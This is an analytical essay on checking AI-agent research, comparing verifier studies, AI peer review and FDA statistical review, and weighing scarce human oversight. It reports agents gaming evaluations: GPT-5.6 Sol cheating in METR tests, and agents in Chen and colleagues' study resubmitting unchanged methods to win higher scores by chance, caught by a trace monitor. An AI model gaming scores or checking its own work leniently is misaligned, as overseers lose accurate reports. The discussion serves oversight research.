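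Probing is harder than rerunning because the checker has to invent a test that would expose a suspected fault. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, April 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether agents can design checks. A verifier here is a program that uses screenshots and the record of actions to decide whether an agent succeeded at a task on a website, such as booking a table. A human expert developed one over three weeks and 32 experiments, and an automated research agent attempted the same job in about a day.

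Rosset and colleagues scored both verifiers by how well their verdicts matched people's, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The expert's verifier reached a kappa of about 0.7, and the agent's levelled off at about 0.55. If chance agreement is 50%, the expert's verifier agreed with people on 85% of tasks and the agent's on about 78%. Rosset and colleagues summarise this as roughly 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. The agent's kappa is about 79% of the expert's, so the 70% must come from some other calculation.

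The agent mostly made small, cautious changes and missed the structural ones that had given the expert the largest gains. One of the expert's lessons was to write the criteria for success before looking at what the agent did, because a model that writes the criteria while looking at the agent's behaviour tends to fit them to that behaviour.

However, when the research agent started from the expert's finished design, it produced a better verifier than the expert had. It could refine a good check but did not find the main ideas by itself. This is only one design problem, and a newer agent might do better. Web tasks are also simpler to judge than research, so an agent might fail on a harder problem.

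### Judging whether the evidence answers the question

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared whole reviews instead of counting errors. It used 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

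OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews and picked the AI review in every pair, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, presumably in 26 of 30 verdicts. If those verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 95%. Verdicts on the same pair are related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

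The AI judge could have been biased towards text by other AI models, so King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI reviewer's style to test for this bias, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They report that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. Kim and colleagues had found AI criticisms less accurate than those of the best human reviewers, but they tested older models on papers from other fields and had scientists judge the criticisms.

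The political scientist Musgrave objects that the judges never saw the original papers, so they may have compared the form of the reviews rather than their scholarship. Musgrave also objects that nobody tested for a preference for AI style, but the version of 28 October describes such a test. A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that scoring the reviews on a list of topics rewards coverage, while a good human reviewer picks out the few points that matter most.

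Musgrave also gave the paper to Claude Opus 5.5, which criticised it for generalising too far from a limited sample. Musgrave had already reached the same view. Their agreement is a small piece of evidence that a model can recognise an overclaim, though Musgrave still rejects the idea that models can replace human judgement.

The study's main limitation as evidence on automated checking is that nobody knew what was wrong with the 124 papers, so the judges could say which review looked better but not which had found the fault that mattered. The reviewers also did not have the trace of any experiment. Other comparisons of AI and human reviews disagree with each other. King and Worthington cite one of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite one at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher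 on five of seven criteria.

Some judgements can't be checked against a known answer. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous, AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who study the concentration of wealth. The audit listed 53 major defects and 94 "major contested choices". A rerun can show whether a formula contains a mistake, but competent economists may disagree about a contested choice even after seeing every calculation. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it appeared six days before a vote on a wealth tax in California. The auditors did not publish their code or data, so outsiders can't easily check the audit.

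People who have tested AI reviewers tend to say that judgement still needs a person. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) reports that the computer scientist James Zou holds this view and finds AI very good at spotting gaps. HIFA's *Peer reviewers using AI to conduct instant 'peer review'* (2026) quotes a study by Lettner and colleagues, which found AI reliable on the objective parts of assessing bias in medical trials but limited where the assessment depended on context. Both sources date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models have since appeared.

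### Whether checking is easier than producing

One argument for rapid automation is that checking work is easier than producing it, so a model that can do research should soon be able to check it. The premise is clearly true for some problems. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes many trial divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

An alleged fault in an experiment is often easy to confirm. If a checker claims that a test example also appears in the training set, anyone can look and see. But a verdict that the experiment is sound can't be confirmed this way, because no list of possible faults is complete. Even for web tasks, Rosset and colleagues call judging whether the agent succeeded "deceptively difficult".

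A thorough check can also take more computing than the original experiment. Shuffling the labels, blanking the inputs and repeating the experiment with three more seeds takes five full runs, and the original result may have taken one. Pielke argues that independent checking now takes far less work than it used to, because an AI system can turn a well-written paper into code, retrieve the data and compare the results. That is true, but the same systems have also made papers easier to produce. Whether checkers can keep up depends on whether the work of checking a paper shrinks faster than the work of producing one.

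### Shared blind spots

A checker trained in the same way as the producer may miss the same errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which it can recognise 60 on a second look. When it checks its own work, it finds 96% of those 60, which leaves about 2 of them and all 40 of the others. A second copy of the same model then finds about 2 of the remaining 42, or 5%. The model would still score 96% on a test that contained only errors of the kind it can recognise.

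Tests with planted errors can therefore overstate how well a model would check another model's work. The problem is worse when a language model plants the errors, as in *FLAWS*, because it will tend to choose errors that models can already recognize.

Agents leave some errors in their own work because they check it too leniently, not because they lack the knowledge to find them. Lee and colleagues found lenient self-checks in most of the traces they read. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the medical test, wrote papers for their study that mostly failed on integrity. Many of the faults were mismatches between the paper and the code, which a model can recognise when asked to compare them. GPT-6 Astra failed four of its own papers when it graded them with a list of specific questions, so a separate check of this kind can catch errors that the same model let through as an author.

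Such a check doesn't help with faults that the model doesn't recognise. A model from another company may not help much either, because the AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues overlapped so much. People and models tend to notice different things, which is the reason for keeping a human checker. That reason gets weaker if models come to find nearly everything that people find.

### A test that would settle the matter

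A convincing test of an automated checker would use real errors made by agents. The checker would pass or reject each of a large set of agent-run experiments, using their full traces. Experts would then search the passed experiments for serious errors, with enough time to rerun the code and reimplement it independently. The checker would also have to pass most of the sound experiments, since it could avoid passing faulty ones by rejecting everything.

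If the experts find no serious error in $n$ passed experiments, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 experiments, at most about 1% of those the checker passes would be faulty, assuming the experts find every error. If they find only half, the limit is about 2%, so the organisers should plant some errors to measure the experts' detection rate. At 20 hours per experiment, the experts would need 6,000 hours, which makes this test far more expensive than one on altered papers.

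The experts should also write down whether each experiment answers its question before they see the automated verdict. If they found nothing that the automated checker had missed, and the result held for a later generation of agents and new kinds of experiment, human checkers would have little left to add. If they found serious errors it had missed in 15 of the 300, mostly in experiments that ran correctly but tested the wrong thing, people would still need to judge the evidence, even if machines did the rest of the checking.

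## Independent statistical review in drug regulation

Drug regulators already pay experts to spend months checking experiments they did not run. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine works before selling it. The company, known as the sponsor, designs and pays for the trials, and may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the drug by the time it applies for approval. FDA statisticians then check the trial results.

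### How the FDA checks a trial

Statistical review starts before there are any results. The sponsor sends the FDA its protocol, the written plan for the trial, and FDA statisticians comment on it. According to the FDA's *Office of Biostatistics* page, they check whether the design fits the medical question, whether the outcome measure is reliable, whether the sponsor has fixed a suitable analysis in advance, and how it will prevent and handle missing data. The sponsor can still change the design at this stage, but a badly chosen outcome measure may be impossible to repair after the trial.

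When the trial ends, the sponsor submits the data for each patient as well as the averages. The files follow two formats from CDISC, a standards organisation. SDTM files hold the data as the hospitals collected them, and ADaM files hold the variables the sponsor calculated from them, such as the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks. A reviewer can therefore trace a published result back to individual measurements, much as a checker traces an agent's number to its logs. The standard formats also let reviewers use the same programs on every application.

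Reviewers then rerun the main analysis and vary it. Under FDA's staff manual *SMG 1268.36* (2018), one statistics division performs original analyses and checks the sponsor's for accuracy. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group. In the drug group, 80 patients finish and 48 of them recover, and in the placebo group, 90 finish and 45 recover. A sponsor that counts only the patients who finished can report recovery rates of 60% for the drug and 50% for the placebo. A reviewer who counts everyone who dropped out as not recovered gets 48% and 45%, so most of the apparent benefit came from leaving those patients out.

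No reanalysis can help if a hospital recorded the data wrongly or invented patients. Inspectors therefore visit some of the trial's sites and compare the submitted data with the patients' records.

The statisticians put their findings in a written review, which the FDA normally publishes if it approves the drug. When LaVange was director of the Office of Biostatistics, she argued in the article *From our perspective* that reviewers have to show their work, particularly when their results differ from the sponsor's. In difficult cases the FDA also convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

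### ICH E9 and the question a trial answers

Many of the statistical rules come from ICH E9, a guideline that regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on in 1998. It separates exploratory work from confirmatory trials, which test a hypothesis stated beforehand. In a confirmatory trial, the sponsor should name the main outcome and describe the main analysis before anyone who will analyse the data learns which patients received the drug. The sponsor should also check whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the analysis.

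Two analyses of the same trial may give different results because they answer different questions, a problem that fixing the analysis can leave unresolved. E9(R1), an addendum from 2019, therefore calls for sponsors to define the estimand, the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate. The definition covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome and how the outcome is summarised (such as by a difference between averages). It also covers intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect the outcome or its meaning.

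The most common example is a patient who stops taking the drug. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in the 80% of patients who keep taking it, and does nothing for the 20% who stop because of side effects. The average effect of prescribing it is 8 points. If the side effects could be prevented and the drug worked equally well in everyone, the effect would be 10 points. Both numbers are correct, but a doctor deciding what to prescribe probably wants the first, and a chemist trying to improve the drug may want the second.

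METR faced a similar choice when it had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which was in effect an intercurrent event. Choosing an estimand beforehand would let readers know which question the headline figure is meant to answer, though it would not make any of METR's three time horizons the true one.

### Europe's raw-data pilot

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied more on the sponsor's own analyses. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, sponsors submit summaries or PDF listings of individual patient data, which are hard to reanalyse. An assessor who doubts a result can ask for another analysis, but the sponsor, which wants a positive result, runs that analysis too.

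Since September 2022, a pilot has let sponsors voluntarily submit patient data in a usable format. EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some added value for assessing drugs, and 93% saw value for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Assessors could use the data to answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the sponsor. They found reanalysis most useful for complex applications and for drugs with a disputed balance of benefits and risks. But Europe's agencies needed more people skilled in statistical programming, biostatistics and modelling how drugs act in the body.

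The report is weak evidence that reanalysis catches errors, because it gives participants' opinions and doesn't count the errors they found or the decisions they changed. The sponsors also volunteered, and a sponsor with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer.

By December 2025 the pilot had grown to 13 applications, and EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026) called it successful. The European Commission has proposed that sponsors submit such data routinely, as part of a wider reform of drug law. EMA expected the reform to take effect in 2028 or later, according to its *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025).

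### What the checking costs

A sponsor pays $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical data in fiscal year 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. This covers only part of the cost, because application fees supply 20% of fee revenue and annual fees on drugs already on the market supply the other 80%, according to a Federal Register notice. Total fee revenue comes to about $23 million per full application, but it also pays for other work, such as advice on planned trials.

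*Meet Sylva Collins, Director of the Office of Biostatistics* (Amstat News, 2020) reports that the office had nearly 250 staff, most with doctorates. In 2019 they reviewed more than 350 applications and advised on more than 2,500 protocols. If each person worked 1,800 hours a year and spent half that time on applications, an application took about 640 hours on average, or roughly four months of one person's work. The average includes generic drugs, so a new drug probably took longer.

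The FDA aims to decide on most entirely new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six if it gives the drug priority. The EMA's limit is 210 days, or 150 for an accelerated review (PharmTech, 2026), excluding the time the sponsor takes to answer questions.

The FDA's drug centre had a net loss of 1,093 employees in fiscal year 2025, after a gain of 259 the year before (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). The FDA said that a fifth of its review staff left during 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The Office of Biostatistics page lists four deputy posts as vacant, including the deputy to the office's director.

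The number of FDA decisions fell only slightly, from 85 in the first half of 2025 to 79 in the first half of 2026, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* cites an analysis showing that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for 53 new drugs approved in 2025. But these figures measure speed. A reviewer who is short of time can still meet a deadline by trying fewer alternative analyses, and outsiders might not notice for years.

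AI may take over some of the review work. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language-model assistant for tasks such as reading and summarising documents. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency's chief AI officer left in May 2026. In September the agency appointed its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). None of this shows whether AI can replace the statisticians' judgement, or how much the FDA relies on AI in statistical reviews.

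### Aducanumab

The review of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows what independent statisticians can and can't do. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, ran two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with the same design and more than 1,600 patients each. Biogen's *Evaluating the Evidence of Aducanumab Treatment Benefit* records that the company halted both in March 2019 after a futility analysis, which estimates partway through a trial how likely it is to succeed if it continues.

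More data had come in by the time the trials stopped. With these data included, EMERGE was positive and ENGAGE was still negative. On a scale from 0 to 18, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo in EMERGE, and 0.03 points more in ENGAGE. Biogen applied for approval in July 2020.

The FDA has traditionally wanted two positive trials. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant benefit in any one trial, so the chances of passing by luck are

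$$\text{both trials positive: } 0.025^2\approx\frac{1}{1600}\qquad\text{at least one of two: } 1-0.975^2\approx\frac{1}{20}$$

Accepting EMERGE and explaining away ENGAGE therefore makes a drug about 80 times as likely to pass by chance. Alexander and colleagues, quoted in NeurologyLive, warn that choosing the better of two trials after seeing the results can mean selecting data because they show what people hoped to find.

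Biogen had raised the maximum dose for carriers of a gene variant called APOE4 partway through the trials, and argued that the trials differed because patients in ENGAGE had received less of the full dose. The ENGAGE patients who received the most did about as well as those in EMERGE, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. The explanation is plausible, but Biogen made this comparison after seeing the results. Patients who received the most of a drug may also differ from the others, for example because they tolerated it better.

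The FDA's medical reviewers largely accepted Biogen's case for aducanumab and called the EMERGE trial the primary evidence of effectiveness (Endpoints News, *'Biased and misleading'*). The statistical reviewers disagreed and called for a new trial (Pink Sheet, *Biogen's Aducanumab*). One of them, Tristan Massie, told the advisory committee in November 2020 that even the positive result from EMERGE did not hold up. In the committee's vote on the evidence, no members supported the drug, ten opposed it and one abstained (Emerson, 2022, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease*). Members also called the FDA's presentation "terrifically one-sided" (Pink Sheet, *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*).

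Some critics blamed the FDA's close work with Biogen. The two set up a "collaborative workstream" in July 2019, minutes of which are among the records released by the House Oversight Committee, and later wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's advisory committee. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, complained that this collaboration had compromised the independence of the FDA's neuroscience staff. The statisticians belonged to a separate office with its own director, which may have made it easier for them to disagree.

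That director, Sylva Collins, opposed any kind of approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, but on different grounds. It used a procedure called accelerated approval, which lets it accept an indirect sign of benefit if the sponsor runs another trial to confirm that patients do better. The sign in this case was the removal of amyloid, and the committee had not voted on whether that was good enough. In December 2021, the EMA's committee recommended refusing the drug in Europe.

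The statisticians had identified the main weakness, which was that the case for the drug depended on favouring one of two conflicting trials. They could not establish whether the drug works. If its true effect was the same in both trials, the best estimate is the average, a benefit of 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from a harm of 0.03 to a benefit of 0.39, so the data are compatible with a small benefit and with none. Parts of the statistical review are also disputed, including whether unusually fast decline in the placebo group explains the result in EMERGE. Only another trial could have established whether the drug works, and Biogen ended the confirmatory trial in 2024 when it took the drug off the market, citing other priorities.

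### How much AI research could copy

Several people have proposed an FDA for AI. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for an agency that would approve some algorithms before companies could sell them. A common objection is that a drug has a defined use and a measurable outcome, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks. That objection applies less to research, since an experiment usually tests a specific claim. But licensing a product is different from checking a result, and a model could pass a safety review even if the paper about it was wrong.

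Analysis plans carry over well to experiments meant to confirm something. But an agent that runs ten experiments a day produces 3,650 a year, and reviewing them all at 640 hours each would take about 2.3 million hours. The FDA avoids this problem by concentrating on the trials that support an application, so a company can screen thousands of chemical compounds in the laboratory without asking an FDA statistician. Reviewers of AI research could likewise ignore exploratory runs and examine one final experiment, with a fixed plan and fresh data, for each claim that other people will rely on.

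Questions also change faster in AI research. A drug trial may investigate the same question for five years, while a machine learning team may drop its question after a week because the first results suggest a better one. Under E9, the team could still explore freely and then write its plan, but a ten-month review would often finish after the team had replaced the model it was studying.

**Access to the data** should be easier than in drug trials. Most machine learning experiments have no patient privacy to protect, and code and logs are easy to copy. But companies keep their best models secret, and agents' traces have no common format like the one for trial data. The EMA's experience with PDF listings suggests that a common format matters almost as much as access. If every trace recorded the seeds, data files and code versions in the same way, a reviewer could write one program to count the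 runs or look for test data in the training set, and use it on every experiment.

The FDA's statisticians could only ask for another trial of aducanumab, but a reviewer of machine learning can run the extra experiment on a small model overnight, with new seeds and new test questions. This could settle many disagreements that would stay open for years in medicine. Reviewers can't do this as easily for the largest models, where one training run can cost more than a drug trial.

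Independence is harder to copy. The FDA's reviewers work for the government, and its staff manual *SMG 1268.3* (2022) makes independent evaluation part of the statisticians' job. Sponsors pay for much of the work, but they can't choose their reviewer, and they owe the fee even if the FDA refuses approval. An AI company that hires its own checkers can drop the strict ones. Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which a later section discusses, solves only part of the problem if the company still decides what they see. The aducanumab case also shows that regular cooperation can weaken independence even when individual reviewers have no money at stake.

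The feature of drug regulation that AI research most clearly lacks is the power to refuse approval. A sponsor hands over its data and accepts a year's delay because it can't legally sell the drug without satisfying the FDA. Nobody needs permission to announce an AI research result. If a conference rejects a paper, the researchers can put it online the same day, and other teams may build on it before anyone has checked it.

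A legal requirement for review doesn't guarantee that the reviewers make the decision, either. In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for very fast reviews of drugs that matched national priorities. Staff feared that the scheme moved decisions from career scientists to political leaders, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*, and two senior officials declined to sign approvals under it. Liu (2026) reported in November, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme.

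Even without a law, an AI company could require independent review on a smaller scale. For example, it could refuse to use a new training method in its next model until a separate team had reproduced the result from the code and data. The method's inventors would then have a reason to cooperate. But the managers who made the rule could set it aside when a deadline was close, much as senior FDA officials overruled their own statisticians on aducanumab.

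## What a shortage of checkers means for human oversight

Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 1,000 experiments a month and its staff can check 50. If the laboratory builds only on checked results, it can use at most 50 of them. More agents would not change that, but another checker who handles ten experiments a month would raise the total by a fifth. If agents produce $N$ results and people can check $C$,

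$$\text{trusted results}=\min(N,C)$$

This is an economic reason to think that checking becomes more valuable as experiments take less effort to run. Under Amdahl's law, a related principle in engineering, the time spent on other stages limits how much speeding up one stage can shorten a job. If a project takes six days to run and four to check, agents that ran it instantly would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic reports this effect in its own work, where human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

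The case is weaker if unchecked results are useful anyway, or if machines can do the checking cheaply.

### When unchecked results are useful

Using an unchecked result is a gamble. If a share $f$ of results are flawed, a sound result brings a gain $G$ and a flawed one a loss $L$, the gamble pays on average when

$$(1-f)\,G>f\,L$$

If 30% of results are flawed, acting on an unchecked result is worthwhile on average as long as the loss from a flawed one is less than about 2.3 times the gain from a sound one. Many exploratory results fall within this limit. A researcher who tries a training trick from an unchecked experiment may lose only an afternoon if it fails. But if the loss is 1,000 times the gain, acting without checking is worthwhile only when fewer than about 0.1% of results are flawed.

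Machines can already do some checks easily, such as comparing reported numbers with a trace, but they are less reliable at judging whether an experiment answers its question. Even when machines can confirm correctness, as in mathematics, people may not keep up with the results. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. A program's check is enough for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, but building on the proof requires understanding it.

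The case for human checkers is therefore strongest where mistakes are expensive and no machine can reliably find them.

### Signs of strain

The best measurements come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46, which is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

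Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Together, these figures give a rough idea of how much human scrutiny the company's code received. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. Each reviewer was doing about as much careful work as before, and most of the extra code did not get careful review.

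The harm from this isn't obvious. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects, and that their share can fall just because the total number of pull requests grows.

Open-source AI projects show a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median increase in code from regular contributors was 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other code. Some of that other code probably came from AI too, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with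 AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review.

The main figures for research itself come from Anthropic's account of its own work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

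If checking skill is becoming scarce, we might expect employers to pay more for it, but there seems to be no published evidence of this in hiring or pay. The nearest evidence on how people spend their time comes from the software company, where the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly through automated reviews and approvals without comment. If other employers do the same, checkers could be in short supply without earning more.

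### What a few checks achieve

Suppose 30% of an agent's results are flawed. People check a fifth of the results and find 30% of the flaws in those, about the rate for the *BMJ*'s reviewers. Of 1,000 results, 300 are flawed, 60 of those get a check, and the checkers catch 18. That leaves 282 flawed results among the 982 that pass, or 28.7%. In general, if people check a share $c$ of the results with a detection rate $d$,

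$$\text{flawed share of results that pass}=\frac{f\,(1-cd)}{1-f\,cd}$$

| Share of results checked | Detection rate | Flawed share of results that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 28.7% |
| 20% | 90% | 26.0% |
| 100% | 30% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 90% | 4.1% |

Checking more results or checking them better achieves little unless the laboratory does both. The formula for trusted results overstated their number because it counted every checked result as trustworthy. Better agents could also help more than extra checkers. If better agents cut the share of flawed results from 30% to 15%, their unchecked results would be more reliable than the earlier agents' results that passed a check catching 30% of flawed results.

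The laboratory would still need to know that the share had fallen, and a small sample can't establish that. Suppose 5% of results are flawed and a person checks 20 at random. Each check has a $0.05\times0.3=1.5\%$ chance of catching a flaw, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-0.015)^{20}\approx0.26$$

If 5% of results are flawed, even a perfect checker would find a flawed one in 20 checks only 64% of the time. A checker with a 30% detection rate would need 153 checks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Finding no flaws in 20 checks is therefore weak evidence of quality. At the same 30% detection rate, this would still happen 5% of the time if 46% of all results were flawed.

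### Why safety research is the hardest case

In most research, an undetected mistake eventually causes a visible problem. If a training method doesn't work, the next model scores no better, and someone looks for the reason. Fewer mistakes come to light this way in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. If a study wrongly finds that a dangerous model is safe, a company may release the model before anyone finds the error. That is worse than a false alarm, which may delay a release by a few weeks.

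Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this argument in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a plan in which agents do more and more of the research used to decide whether the next model is safe, and they assume that the agents are not sabotaging it. Researchers cannot safely test a model in situations where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests. Someone must then judge how much the substitutes reveal about the model's real behaviour, with no known correct answer to check that judgement against.

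Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will clear it 0.1% of the time. If they share a flaw that makes them fail together, all three will clear it 10% of the time. The overall assessment may therefore be badly wrong even if every experiment is reported correctly. Using agents makes shared flaws more likely, because many copies of one model do the work.

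Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' mistakes to be harder for people to spot. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss. Some will be mistakes that a human researcher would rarely make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has measured how often it does.

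### What people checked for Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a favourable case, in which the researchers could measure success. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and complying with harmful requests. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program scored the result on several benchmarks. For all ten kinds, the best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

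On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents had an advantage, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could inspect by rerunning them. People checked the benchmarks instead. For each one, they read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses to confirm that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to measure. With four to six safety benchmarks for each of ten failures, that comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items, and the total doesn't grow as the agents try more methods. This is a good use of scarce attention, but 25 examples is a small sample. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a reader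 who never missed an error would still have a 28% chance of finding no wrong labels in the sample.

Other models checked the methods. One monitor compared each method's code with the agent's description of it, and another looked for cheating in the traces. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

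An automatic check can also miss something a person would want to know. The system rejected methods that significantly harmed a model's general abilities, and all ten reported methods passed. Yet scores for following instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test had only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in 1,000. Chen and colleagues disclose the falls and explain that the check only rules out a collapse.

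Their approach also depends on having a benchmark. They warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### Ways to ration human checking

**Checking by consequence** means putting the most effort into the results that matter most. Mo proposes automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review for high-stakes claims. Suppose checkers have time for 200 checks, and only 50 of 1,000 results will affect the decision to release a model. If each check catches 30% of flaws, four independent checks of each of those 50 results would find $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, of the flaws. The share of flawed results would fall from 30% before checking to about 9% among those that pass. The gain would be smaller in practice, because checkers tend to miss the same flaws.

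This approach leaves the other 950 results without human review. The main objection is that nobody can be sure which results will matter. An experiment on filtering data may look unimportant until the company uses the filter to train its next model.

**Random audits** can reveal problems in the work that nobody thought important. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead of the results. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could explain it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable verified more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit may improve checking.

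They calculate that if 25% of all projects would fail an audit, 17 audits every three months would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming auditors recognise every failure. If auditors recognised only half of the failures, the chance would be 90%, and it would drop to 35% if, in addition, only 5% of projects would fail. The audits would also take up time that experts could spend checking experiments. A more basic objection is that researchers can understand an experiment well and still have overlooked a bug in it. Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company.

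**Requiring traceable work** makes each check faster. Chen and colleagues had agents describe every method in a short paper before training, and the system locked the text so that agents could not change it after seeing the score. Agents can write such records with little work, but storing full traces costs money and can raise privacy problems, as Mo acknowledges. *Skills, Benchmarks, and Verification Are What AI-Assisted Research Needs* reports a preliminary survey in which many AI researchers used AI for coding but few had verified workflows for the rest of their research. The main objection is that traces help only if someone examines them, and a long trace can take longer to read than the experiment took to run.

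**Slowing production** would stop unchecked work from piling up. A laboratory could, for example, forbid its agents to start new experiments while more than 100 results were waiting for review. Bodkin and colleagues mention other proposals, including limits on computing for research into more capable models and a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. Slowing down would mean losing some research that would have made AI safer. The main objection is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development. Slowing production also wouldn't raise the detection rate unless checkers used the extra time to check more thoroughly. Otherwise, checkers who find 30% of flaws would still miss 70%, even with time to check everything.

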